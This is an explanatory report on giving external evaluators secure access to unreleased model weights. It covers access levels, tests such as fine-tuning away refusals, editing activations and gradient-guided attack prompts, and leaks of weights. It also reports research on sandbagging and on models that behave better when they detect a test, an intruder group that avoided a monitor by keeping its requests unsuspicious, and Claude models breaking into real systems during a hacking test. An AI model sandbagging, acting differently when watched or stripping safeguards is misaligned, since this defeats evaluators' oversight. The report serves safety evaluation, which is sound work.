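# Secure access to unreleased model weights for external pre-release evaluators

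## What pre-release access to model weights means

Pre-release access to model weights lets people outside an AI developer test a model by working directly with its weights, the numbers underlying the model, before the developer publishes them. These external evaluators work for private research organisations or governments. They look for dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help with building a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and check how well the developer's precautions hold up. The developer has to give them this access without losing control of the files that contain the weights.

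### Weights and what their holder can do

A language model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are the numbers the network multiplies by. Training starts them at random values and adjusts them slightly, many times over, until the predictions are good. The trained weights are stored in ordinary files, whose size is the number of weights times the space each one takes up. A model with a trillion parameters (roughly a trillion weights) takes up about one terabyte at 8 bits per weight, or two at 16 bits. A terabyte fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit connection can transfer it in a little over two hours. Running a model that large takes a server full of specialised chips, but anyone with the money can rent one.

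Most people use a model without having access to its weights, through a website or an API (application programming interface) that passes their requests to the developer's servers and returns the answers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the report of a taskforce at the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between a model, which is the network with its weights, and a system, which is the model plus a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. Customers of an online service use the system, and the developer can log or block their requests, close their accounts or tighten a filter overnight.

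Someone who holds a model's weights can run it without filters or logs and read the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. They can also fine-tune the model, which changes its weights by training it further on a smaller set of data. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but others with the weights can use it to teach the model to stop refusing.

### Why an open-weight release changes the test

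In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The download doesn't include the filters that run on the developer's servers. The model will still refuse some requests, but a user with suitable data and some computing time can train those refusals away. Testing the model only with its safeguards in place therefore doesn't show what a hostile user could do with it. Evaluators also need to remove the safeguards and try hard to draw out the model's full capabilities. They call this second task capability elicitation, and for a downloadable model it has to include fine-tuning, because attackers will fine-tune. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes in a footnote that fine-tuning access is especially valuable for models that downstream users can modify, and gives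 open-weight models as its first example.

Publishing weights is also permanent. In a discussion of weight theft, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the evaluation nonprofit METR in January 2025, observes that taking a model off a public API ends misuse by outsiders, but possessing the weights still creates a risk of theft even if all training stops. Publication is the extreme case, because there can be any number of copies and nobody can switch them off. The developer can post a corrected version, but the old one stays in circulation and a malicious user will keep it.

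The timing of a finding matters far more for a model with open weights than for one behind an API. If an evaluator discovers a dangerous capability in a hosted model a month after launch, the developer can still add a filter or suspend the service. With open weights, the developer can respond usefully only before publication, by retraining the model, publishing a weaker one, offering the model only through an API, or withholding it. The more serious error is a false negative, where the model has the capability but the tests miss it.

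### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Evaluators describe the depth of their access on a scale borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, they send prompts to the model and see its outputs. In Charnock and colleagues' classification, they may also query checkpoints (saved states of the model from different points in training), read the raw chain of thought (the working text a model writes before its answer), switch off input and output filters, and query a "helpful-only" variant that was never trained to refuse.

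Grey-box access gives an evaluator partial access to a model's internals, within limits the developer sets. The evaluator may see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, usually as log-probabilities, or some of its activations, the intermediate values the network computes as it processes text. The evaluator may also be able to submit data for fine-tuning. For example, if a model gives a particular one-token answer with probability 1 in 1,000, an evaluator with black-box access who draws 100 samples has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can read log-probabilities gets that probability from one query.

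White-box access means full use of the weights, activations and gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in each weight, or in the input, would change a measured result. Gradients make efficient training and efficient attacks possible. With white-box access, an evaluator can also write a custom loss function, the formula that determines what fine-tuning rewards and penalizes.

Researchers draw the line between grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access and fine-tuning with a custom loss function as white-box access. Hurel and colleagues include training data and development documents in their definition of white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues treat those materials as a separate question of information. White-box access also doesn't require giving the evaluator a copy of the weights.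 An evaluator can compute gradients through a suitable interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Most proposals for secure access depend on this separation between how deeply an evaluator can work with a model and where its weights are stored.

### Three access levels

Evaluators need more than depth of access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time, and combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They also match the levels to standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

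| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: API queries, checkpoints, helpful-only variants, chain of thought, filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from training data, system prompt, brief statements about internal tests, a description of the safeguards and their measured performance | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning without content restrictions, control over sampling, log-probabilities, filter responses | AL1 plus tool configurations, run-time settings, a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
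| AL3 | AL2 plus full activations and gradients, custom loss functions, direct access to the filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

One kind of access does not easily make up for the lack of another. A backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) may be very hard to find by prompting, even for an evaluator who can read the whole training set. Similarly, a team with only five days can make little use of a large set of internal reports.

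Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step changes or for cases where the decision to deploy depends on the result. This ordering is sensible for a model that stays behind an API, but it fits open-weight models less well, because anyone who downloads one gets everything in the AL3 model column except the developer's filters, and has no deadline. If the purpose is to test what future users could do, the way the developer plans to release the model should count for at least as much as the size of the capability jump. Their last condition would still call for AL3 before an open-weight release, since the decision to publish weights should depend on the result.

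### What evaluators receive today

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators mostly got black-box access, limited information that they often could not verify, and days rather than weeks for testing. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. As far as the public record went, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

Evaluations published since then look much the same on the first count. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, through an API with the biological content filter off. The model's own refusals were still in place, and on a set of protein-design tasks it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining answers. This is an inconvenience when assessing a closed model, whose customers will also encounter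 refusals, but it would leave a central gap in the assessment of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloaded the weights could train the refusals out.

In June, METR had API access to the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to a "railfree" version (presumably one without guardrails) and to the raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. In September, METR tested the capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days of API access, half the minimum in AL1 (METR, 2026).

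Evaluators' access to information has expanded faster than their access to weights. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. Any of the companies could have withdrawn partway through without the public being told.

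In the autumn the discussion moved to "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company for an extended period. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that until recently outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, even though some of the worst risks may arise much earlier. OpenAI did, however, give outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for access equal to that of a company's "own highly privileged employees", including the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces.

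Anthropic has gone furthest towards this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The first product of this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

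OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI will provide checkpoints, source code and training data as each assessment requires. For METR, access to checkpoints means sampling from them, which is still querying. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, will analyse model internals, which is a real step beyond black-box access. However, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

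Most of the documented growth in evaluators' access during 2026 has been in the information and time they are given. Both help evaluators judge how a company runs its models internally. They help less in judging what a stranger could turn an open-weight model into, because evaluators need to fine-tune the model to find that out.

### Access routes and the risk of a leak

Evaluators can get deeper access in four main ways. They can work on the developer's machines at its premises. They can send fine-tuning jobs and inspection requests remotely, through an interface to servers the developer controls. They can run their tests inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor that encrypts code and data so that even the machine's owner can't read them, or use cryptographic methods that prove something about a model without revealing its weights. Or the developer can send a copy of the model to a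 government facility or private laboratory, which can then run any tests it chooses.

Deeper access lets evaluators reach better-founded conclusions, but it also gives them, or anyone who breaks into their systems, more to steal. According to Hurel and colleagues, developers restrict access because they worry about security, and evaluators then lack what they need for an effective assessment. The harm from a breach depends heavily on the route of access. For example, the owner of a stolen API key can cancel it, but a developer cannot cancel stolen weights. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which worked only for public models.

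Model weights need protection before release even if the developer plans to publish them within weeks. The evaluation is meant to inform the decision to publish, and a leak would make the weights public whatever the evaluation found. The evaluator's copy may also be more dangerous than the one intended for the public, if the developer has removed its safeguards or the evaluator has fine-tuned it to bring out harmful skills.

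Most published work on secure evaluator access was written for models whose weights stay private, not for models whose weights will be released publicly. The RUSI taskforce, which drew on 39 experts and three workshops with support from Google, limited itself to closed models and left out access by government regulators. Charnock and colleagues borrowed some techniques from research on open-weight models, but they based their access levels on what closed developers do now or might do next. Much of the security advice still applies, since an open-weight model is as secret as any other before release. The judgements about how much access is enough apply less well, because they assume that the developer will still control users' access to the model after testing.

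## Which safety tests need the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the first full argument that outside evaluators need more than the ability to prompt a model. It lists the techniques evaluators use and the access each one requires. Prompts alone allow test sets, hand-written attacks and some automated attacks. Token probabilities, gradients, activations and fine-tuning each allow further techniques. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, where evaluators can run any process on the model through an interface but can't copy its parameters. According to the paper's table, this permits everything else that full white-box access permits.

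Strictly speaking, every test that Casper and colleagues list requires the evaluator only to run certain operations on the weights, not to hold them. They supported their case mainly with a survey of earlier research, and some of their clearest evidence on attacks came from image classifiers. Later experiments have tested parts of their case on language models.

### Prompting and token probabilities

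Prompting tests need only black-box access, because the evaluator submits questions or tasks, sometimes with tools such as a web browser, and grades the text the model returns. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) coded 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access researchers need. Only six of the papers relied entirely on an API, and five of those were about evaluation. None of the six were among the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Interviewees thought evaluators could still learn a lot from prompts, but expected future evaluations to need more access.

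Prompting can prove that a model has an ability but can't rule one out, because evaluators can't try every prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>100</sup> prompts of 20 tokens, and any untried one might work. The best result an evaluator finds is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

An evaluator who can see token probabilities can check how likely the model is to give each possible answer to a question. This needs only light grey-box access. A single query can reveal an answer too rare to turn up in a hundred samples. Probabilities can also guide an automated search for prompts that break a safeguard. They help less on long tasks, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on what the model's tools return. They also don't undo training that taught the model to withhold an answer.

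### Fine-tuning to recover suppressed abilities

For this test, the evaluator supplies a small training set, runs the training, and compares the model's scores before and after. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much such tests reveal that prompting misses. They took Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove a model's knowledge of one subject and keep the rest. The subject was biology with possible uses in weapons. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. Then they tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven attacks, five that searched for prompts and six that altered the model's activations or weights.

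The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of the subject. The unlearning method with the best balance between forgetting and general usefulness lowered the score to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised it to only 28%, so an evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

Across the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64. Fine-tuning also matched or beat, on 60 models, a set of prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) contributed and kept secret from most of the team. Each fine-tuning run used at most 128 examples and 16 updates to the weights. For six of the eight methods, a single update on 64 examples added more than 25 percentage points. Such a large gain from so little training suggests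 that fine-tuning uncovered knowledge the models still had rather than teaching them the subject afresh.

These results come from one small model and a multiple-choice test, so the numbers may not carry over to a frontier model. But the basic finding is hard to dismiss for an open-weight release, because almost anyone can run 16 updates. Developers have not always tested for it. According to Che and colleagues, Meta did not mention attacks of this kind when it described its testing before the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

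The evaluator needs to submit training data of their choosing and query the resulting model. A developer can offer this remotely, but the test won't work if a content filter rejects harmful training data.

### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a much larger test of this sort on its gpt-oss models before publishing their weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They worked on a near-final checkpoint of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. They also trained one version for biology,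 with expert data and a web browser, and another for hacking, on 264 challenges from security competitions.

On a set of open-ended questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the experts' roughly 20%. The fine-tuned version was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that skill. It was also compared with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold for biological risk. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On four further tests, run with SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average.

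Hacking scores barely changed. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the browser rarely helped. Most of the model's failures were general ones, such as mismanaging time or giving up too early.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to the browsing tool and the removal of refusals. An evaluator with good tools and a version of gpt-oss with its safeguards removed could probably have found most of what full fine-tuning revealed. This may not hold for other models, because OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less for an attacker to add. Wallace and colleagues also listed reasons a real attacker might do better, including their own use of small datasets and simple tools, and warned that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar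 pace.

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method, but they saw much less than OpenAI's own researchers did. According to METR (2025), reviewers initially received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. METR doesn't list access to any model. Reviewers could then question the researchers in a one-hour session, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

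OpenAI also limited the scope of the review by asking for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11. Some of these improved the study. For example, at METR's request, OpenAI reported more clearly which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability. When METR asked what score would count as High, OpenAI said it had preregistered thresholds but did not share them. Reviewers in this position can catch a flawed method but can't find out whether a different fine-tuning run would have raised the model's capabilities further.

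### Whether safeguards survive retraining

An evaluator can use fine-tuning to measure the strength of a safeguard as well as the ability it blocks. The evaluator retrains the safeguarded model in a series of runs and records how many examples or updates it takes before the safeguard fails. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe a variant that compares a model's safety before and after someone adapts it for an ordinary purpose. This comparison also matters for open-weight models, since many people who download a model will retrain it and may weaken its safeguards by accident.

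Some developers try to build safeguards that resist retraining. One such method, Tamper Attack Resistance, withstood eight of nine fine-tuning attacks in Che and colleagues' experiment. However, the resulting model scored 0.12 on a test of written answers, down from 0.78, and often struggled to write fluently. An evaluator therefore has to measure general usefulness as well as resistance to avoid mistaking a broken model for a safe one.

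OpenAI had put a different safeguard into gpt-oss by filtering hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced in the same way, to stop refusing, and then compared them. They found no sign that the reduction had lowered gpt-oss's biology scores. They did not try training gpt-oss on the missing material, which someone with the weights could do.

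Tests of whether fine-tuning can defeat a safeguard need the same grey-box access as other fine-tuning tests, but with more training jobs. An attacker can keep trying until something works, so limiting evaluators to two or three jobs would make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

### Removing refusals by editing internals

An evaluator can also suppress refusals without any training. The evaluator runs the model on a set of requests it refuses and a set it answers, then compares the activations. The difference approximates an internal signal for refusing. If the evaluator removes that signal while the model runs, or edits the weights so that it no longer forms, the model will answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

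Charnock and colleagues classify changing a model's activations as white-box access, but it need not reveal much about the weights. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can switch off part of a model and watch how its behaviour changes without knowing the values in that part. A remote interface could let evaluators make such changes and return only the model's answers.

Che and colleagues provide indirect evidence that refusals are vulnerable to this kind of interference. They attacked nine versions of Llama 3 8B that others had fine-tuned, eight of them to refuse harmful requests. Tampering defeated every safety method, though the attacks disturbed activations in a more general way and also included fine-tuning.

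If the developer supplies a version of the model with its safeguards removed, an evaluator can test that version through black-box access instead of editing the weights to remove refusals. The evaluator then has to trust that the developer removed the refusals thoroughly and without damaging the model's abilities. An evaluator with the weights could check this by making the edit independently and comparing the two versions.

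### Gradient-based attacks

For a gradient-based attack, the evaluator enters a harmful request and the kind of answer they want to provoke. Software uses gradients to find changes to the prompt that make that answer more likely, repeating this until it has text that works. The text often looks like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of it. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed with gradients on an open-weight model and then worked on the closed ones.

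The evaluator needs gradients, which count as white-box access. An evaluator who has only token probabilities can estimate gradients over many queries, but this is slower and less exact.

Gradient-guided prompt search is less informative than fine-tuning for testing an open-weight release. In Che and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning matched or beat prompt attacks that included gradient-guided searches, and an attacker who has the weights can retrain the model instead of searching for prompts. The search results matter more to companies that plan to host the published model with its refusals in place, because their customers can only send prompts.

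### Reading activations

Activations can show what a model represents internally, whether or not it appears in the output. The evaluator runs the model on texts that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest statements, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to use the activations to tell the texts apart. The probe can then score any new text.

Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An evaluator limited to prompts can only look for bias in the model's answers, but one with access to activations can also check whether the model's internal state distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence that the model treats both groups equally than any number of sample conversations.

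Evaluators need grey-box access to read activations at chosen layers. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher may be able to train a probe without seeing the exact activations, so a developer could run the calculation itself and send back the scores. More detailed methods need white-box access because they trace a behaviour to particular components by changing activations as well as reading them.

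### Detecting deliberate underperformance

A low test score means little if the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might sandbag because of its own goals or because someone trained it to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI ran a contest to see whether evaluators could detect sandbagging.

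A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password that let the researchers confirm the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team. The blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers using transcripts, prompts and probes, and another 80 hours in which it could also fine-tune the models.

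In the first phase, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers and missed a sandbagger that had learned to imitate a weaker model. The sandbagger's transcripts contained nothing suspicious, but probes gave it raised deception scores across many tests. The team wasn't confident enough in the probes to act on this, and double negatives also raised the scores.

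Fine-tuning helped more. The blue team trained each model on a single correct answer to a test question, and the sandbagger it had missed improved so much that the team identified it with confidence. Later analysis showed that the same method would have raised the other sandbagger's score by about 35 points on the one test where it held back, but the team had run out of time to try it there. The team still got only two out of five right, partly because honest models sometimes also improved by ten points. These gains make it harder to catch a sandbagger, but they matter less to someone deciding whether to publish weights, who mainly needs to know how well the model can perform.

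Training the models not to refuse did not change the sandbagging models' scores. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that deliberately underperform without being trained to.

A model's outputs alone can reveal crude sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama 3 8B was told to do badly and favoured particular answer positions, whatever the question. The researchers accept that a more sophisticated model could copy an honest pattern of answers. Access to a model's internals has not solved the problem either. In experiments on small models, *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that probes wrongly flagged 99% of examples from harmlessly fine-tuned models,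 and that a short round of fine-tuning failed to restore a hidden ability. Fine-tuning is the best method so far, but evaluators need to be able to try it in several ways.

### Models that recognise tests

Some models behave better when they detect a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (May 2026) argues that this makes white-box access necessary. Frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have written in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Others may notice without writing it down. In that case, an evaluator who sees only the text can't tell whether good behaviour would continue after release, and has to look inside the model or interfere with its beliefs about its situation.

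Apollo Research cites evidence from Anthropic, which examined its Claude Mythos Preview model with probes and a tool that translates activations into words. Anthropic found that the model recognized a test without saying so at a rate of 6.5%, and said so at a rate of 0.8%. Apollo Research also cites its own work with OpenAI, in which they edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing o3's thoughts about being tested raised its rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

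*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Evaluators can measure part of this awareness without seeing the model's internals. In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI counted how often models mentioned a test in their outputs or reasoning, and separately asked models to tell test material from real use. Counting mentions misses awareness that a model doesn't express, and asking shows what it can recognise when prompted, which may differ from what it notices during an ordinary test.

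Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, and activations. If a developer can steer a model away from thinking it is being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to get the same function. Apollo sells evaluations, so it would benefit from these standards, but its reasoning doesn't depend on this interest.

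The evidence is stronger for some items on this list than for others. The largest effect came from editing the text of o3's reasoning, which requires more access than an ordinary API provides, but not access to activations or gradients. Steering a model through its activations is less dependable. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that probes could separate test-like from ordinary contexts in 35 open models, but that steering the corresponding signal at a single layer hardly changed the behaviour of the three models tried. Steering at three layers at once in Llama 3.1 8B did reduce its ability to tell the two contexts apart, from 0.676 to 0.552 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. An interface that allowed changes at only one layer might therefore be of little use.

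A prompt sometimes works better than an intervention on a model's internals. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) reports experiments on a model that produces a special marker when it takes its situation for a test. Telling the model in the system prompt that it was not being evaluated nearly eliminated the marker on every dataset, while steering its activations was less effective. This is weak evidence against Apollo Research's position, because a more capable model might not believe such a statement.

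Apollo Research also focuses mainly on loss of control, meaning what a model might do of its own accord. Before an open-weight release, a large part of the question is what people could make the model do, and how it behaved while being watched matters little once someone has retrained it for harm. The model's own tendencies still matter for everyone who runs it as published, especially since the developer won't be able to monitor those users.

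### How far a safeguards-removed version goes

A developer could offer a simpler alternative by keeping the weights on its own servers, removing the model's safeguards, and letting evaluators prompt that version remotely. The gpt-oss results suggest that this would often reveal most of the danger, since removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the gain in biology. It would also have prevented the refusals that spoiled part of SecureBio's GPT-5.5 tests.

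In two of the experiments above, though, prompting a version without safeguards would have failed to reveal the models' abilities. Che and colleagues' unlearned models appeared not to know the answers rather than refusing to give them, and prompts mostly failed to show otherwise. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models would also have gone undetected, because training away refusals left their scores unchanged. In both experiments, a small amount of fine-tuning on the subject or task restored the missing ability.

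If evaluators can also fine-tune the safeguards-removed version remotely on their own data, they can cover most of what these experiments found. This combination probably gives most of the benefit of white-box access for judging how a malicious user could adapt an open-weight model. Its main weakness is that fine-tuning a model to full performance requires examples of good performance, which evaluators may not have for tasks that no expert can demonstrate. When evaluators are testing a model's honesty or goals, training it to give the desired answer would destroy what they want to measure.

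Activations are most useful for those questions, but the tools for interpreting them aren't yet reliable enough to be the sole basis for a release decision. Probes pointed to the right model in Taylor and colleagues' contest, but the blue team couldn't rely on them. Soopal and colleagues' probes reacted to any kind of fine-tuning, which is a particular problem when every version with its safeguards removed has itself been fine-tuned. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager's interviewees agreed that mature interpretability methods would be valuable for evaluation but disagreed about whether the methods would mature. The 2026 results don't settle that disagreement. For now, a warning from a probe is a good reason to investigate further, but the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

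### Minimum access for each test

The access labels in this table follow the classification by Charnock and colleagues.

| Test | What the evaluator puts in | What comes out | Minimum access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Questions, tasks and tools | Answers and, if shared, reasoning | Black-box, with a safeguards-removed version to test misuse |
| Sampling with token probabilities | Questions and possible answers | The probability of each answer | Grey-box: log-probabilities |
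| Fine-tuning to recover abilities | A small training set, then a test | Scores before and after training | Grey-box: fine-tuning without content restrictions |
| Checking for deliberate underperformance | One or more correct answers to train on | The rise in score, which may also occur in honest models | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the task being tested |
| Checking whether safeguards survive retraining | A safeguarded model and many training runs | The amount of training needed to break the safeguard | Grey-box: repeated fine-tuning without content restrictions |
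| Removing refusals by editing internals | Requests the model refuses and requests it answers | Answers with refusals suppressed | White-box: changes to activations or weights; black-box if the developer supplies a safeguards-removed version |
| Gradient-based attacks | A harmful request and a target answer | A prompt that defeats the safeguards | White-box: gradients |
| Reading activations with a probe | Texts that differ in one respect | A score for each new text | Grey-box: activations at chosen layers, or probe scores alone |
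| Steering a model that recognises tests | A test and a change to the model's internal state | Behaviour with and without the change | White-box: changes to activations at several layers |

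## How weights leak through evaluators and what a leak costs

The best-documented leaks of model weights came through researchers and customers who had received copies from the developer. They held the files on much the same terms as an evaluator with a copy would, though they weren't testing an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities. Several incidents in 2026 involved outside testers. Strangers used a model or a model gained access to the internet, but no weights leaked, as far as the companies have disclosed.

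### Leaks by authorised recipients

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose largest version has 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers it approved. Within days, the full model appeared on BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer file-sharing network. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley described the release and leak in a letter that June to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). At 16 bits per weight, the largest version takes up about 130 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in 17 minutes.

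The senators called the outcome predictable and Meta's protections "seemingly minimal". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API or a restricted environment on its own machines instead. They didn't identify who had posted the files. Zuckerberg declined to comment, according to VentureBeat, but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science.

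Hurel and colleagues classify the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure and blame both human and technical errors, but the senators mention no technical failure in their account. Meta sent the files out on purpose, and the exposure was accidental only in that Meta didn't intend them to spread further.

The French company Mistral lost control of a model in a similar way. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and someone posted a link on the message board 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model expected prompts in Mistral's format and came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it, VentureBeat reported.

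Mensch described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy carried a watermark. It was also quantised, meaning that each weight was stored in fewer bits so that the model could run on cheaper hardware. Even so, The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most early user tests. Someone soon posted a version converted back to an unquantised format. Mistral apparently had no plans to get the files taken down, and Mensch only suggested on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution".

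No break-in is known in either case, so stronger defences against outsiders might not have helped. The number of people holding a copy probably mattered more. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five holders and 63% with a hundred.

### Stolen and shared credentials

Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking skills. A small group from a private online forum got access the same day. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, traces the entry to the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup,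 to work out where to find the model. Anthropic said it had no indication the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment. Bloomberg's source claimed the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

This is the closest public case to a leak through an evaluator. The group could use the model but, as far as anyone has reported, couldn't copy it, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

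The group kept its access for about two weeks before Bloomberg's report, and reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that nobody would notice. A monitor that looks only for harmful requests can miss an intruder who doesn't make any. For the same reason, it could miss someone copying files.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, who thought a leak was inevitable. Anthropic had given the model to about 40 companies, and Lindner estimated that thousands of people there probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have gained access, but his only evidence was that an online forum had.

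A related danger is that an evaluator's account stays open after the test ends. Hurel and colleagues call this access persistence, but their example doesn't fit it well. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that an Anthropic contractor had left a folder open to the public. It contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. The folder was badly configured, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone's permission should have expired. Forgotten accounts are a familiar problem in computer security, but there seems to be no well-documented case of one exposing an unreleased model.

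### Misconfigured storage and networks

Developers make configuration mistakes too. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) found details of an unreleased Anthropic model in a data store the company had left unsecured. The files were mostly drafts and images for its website, and Anthropic said they didn't involve its AI systems. If the store had contained weights, anyone who found it could have downloaded the model.

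A mistake in an outside evaluator's environment had worse consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests run in environments built by Irregular, a company that specialises in such tests. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In six runs, Claude models looking for a hidden piece of data broke into the real systems of three organisations.

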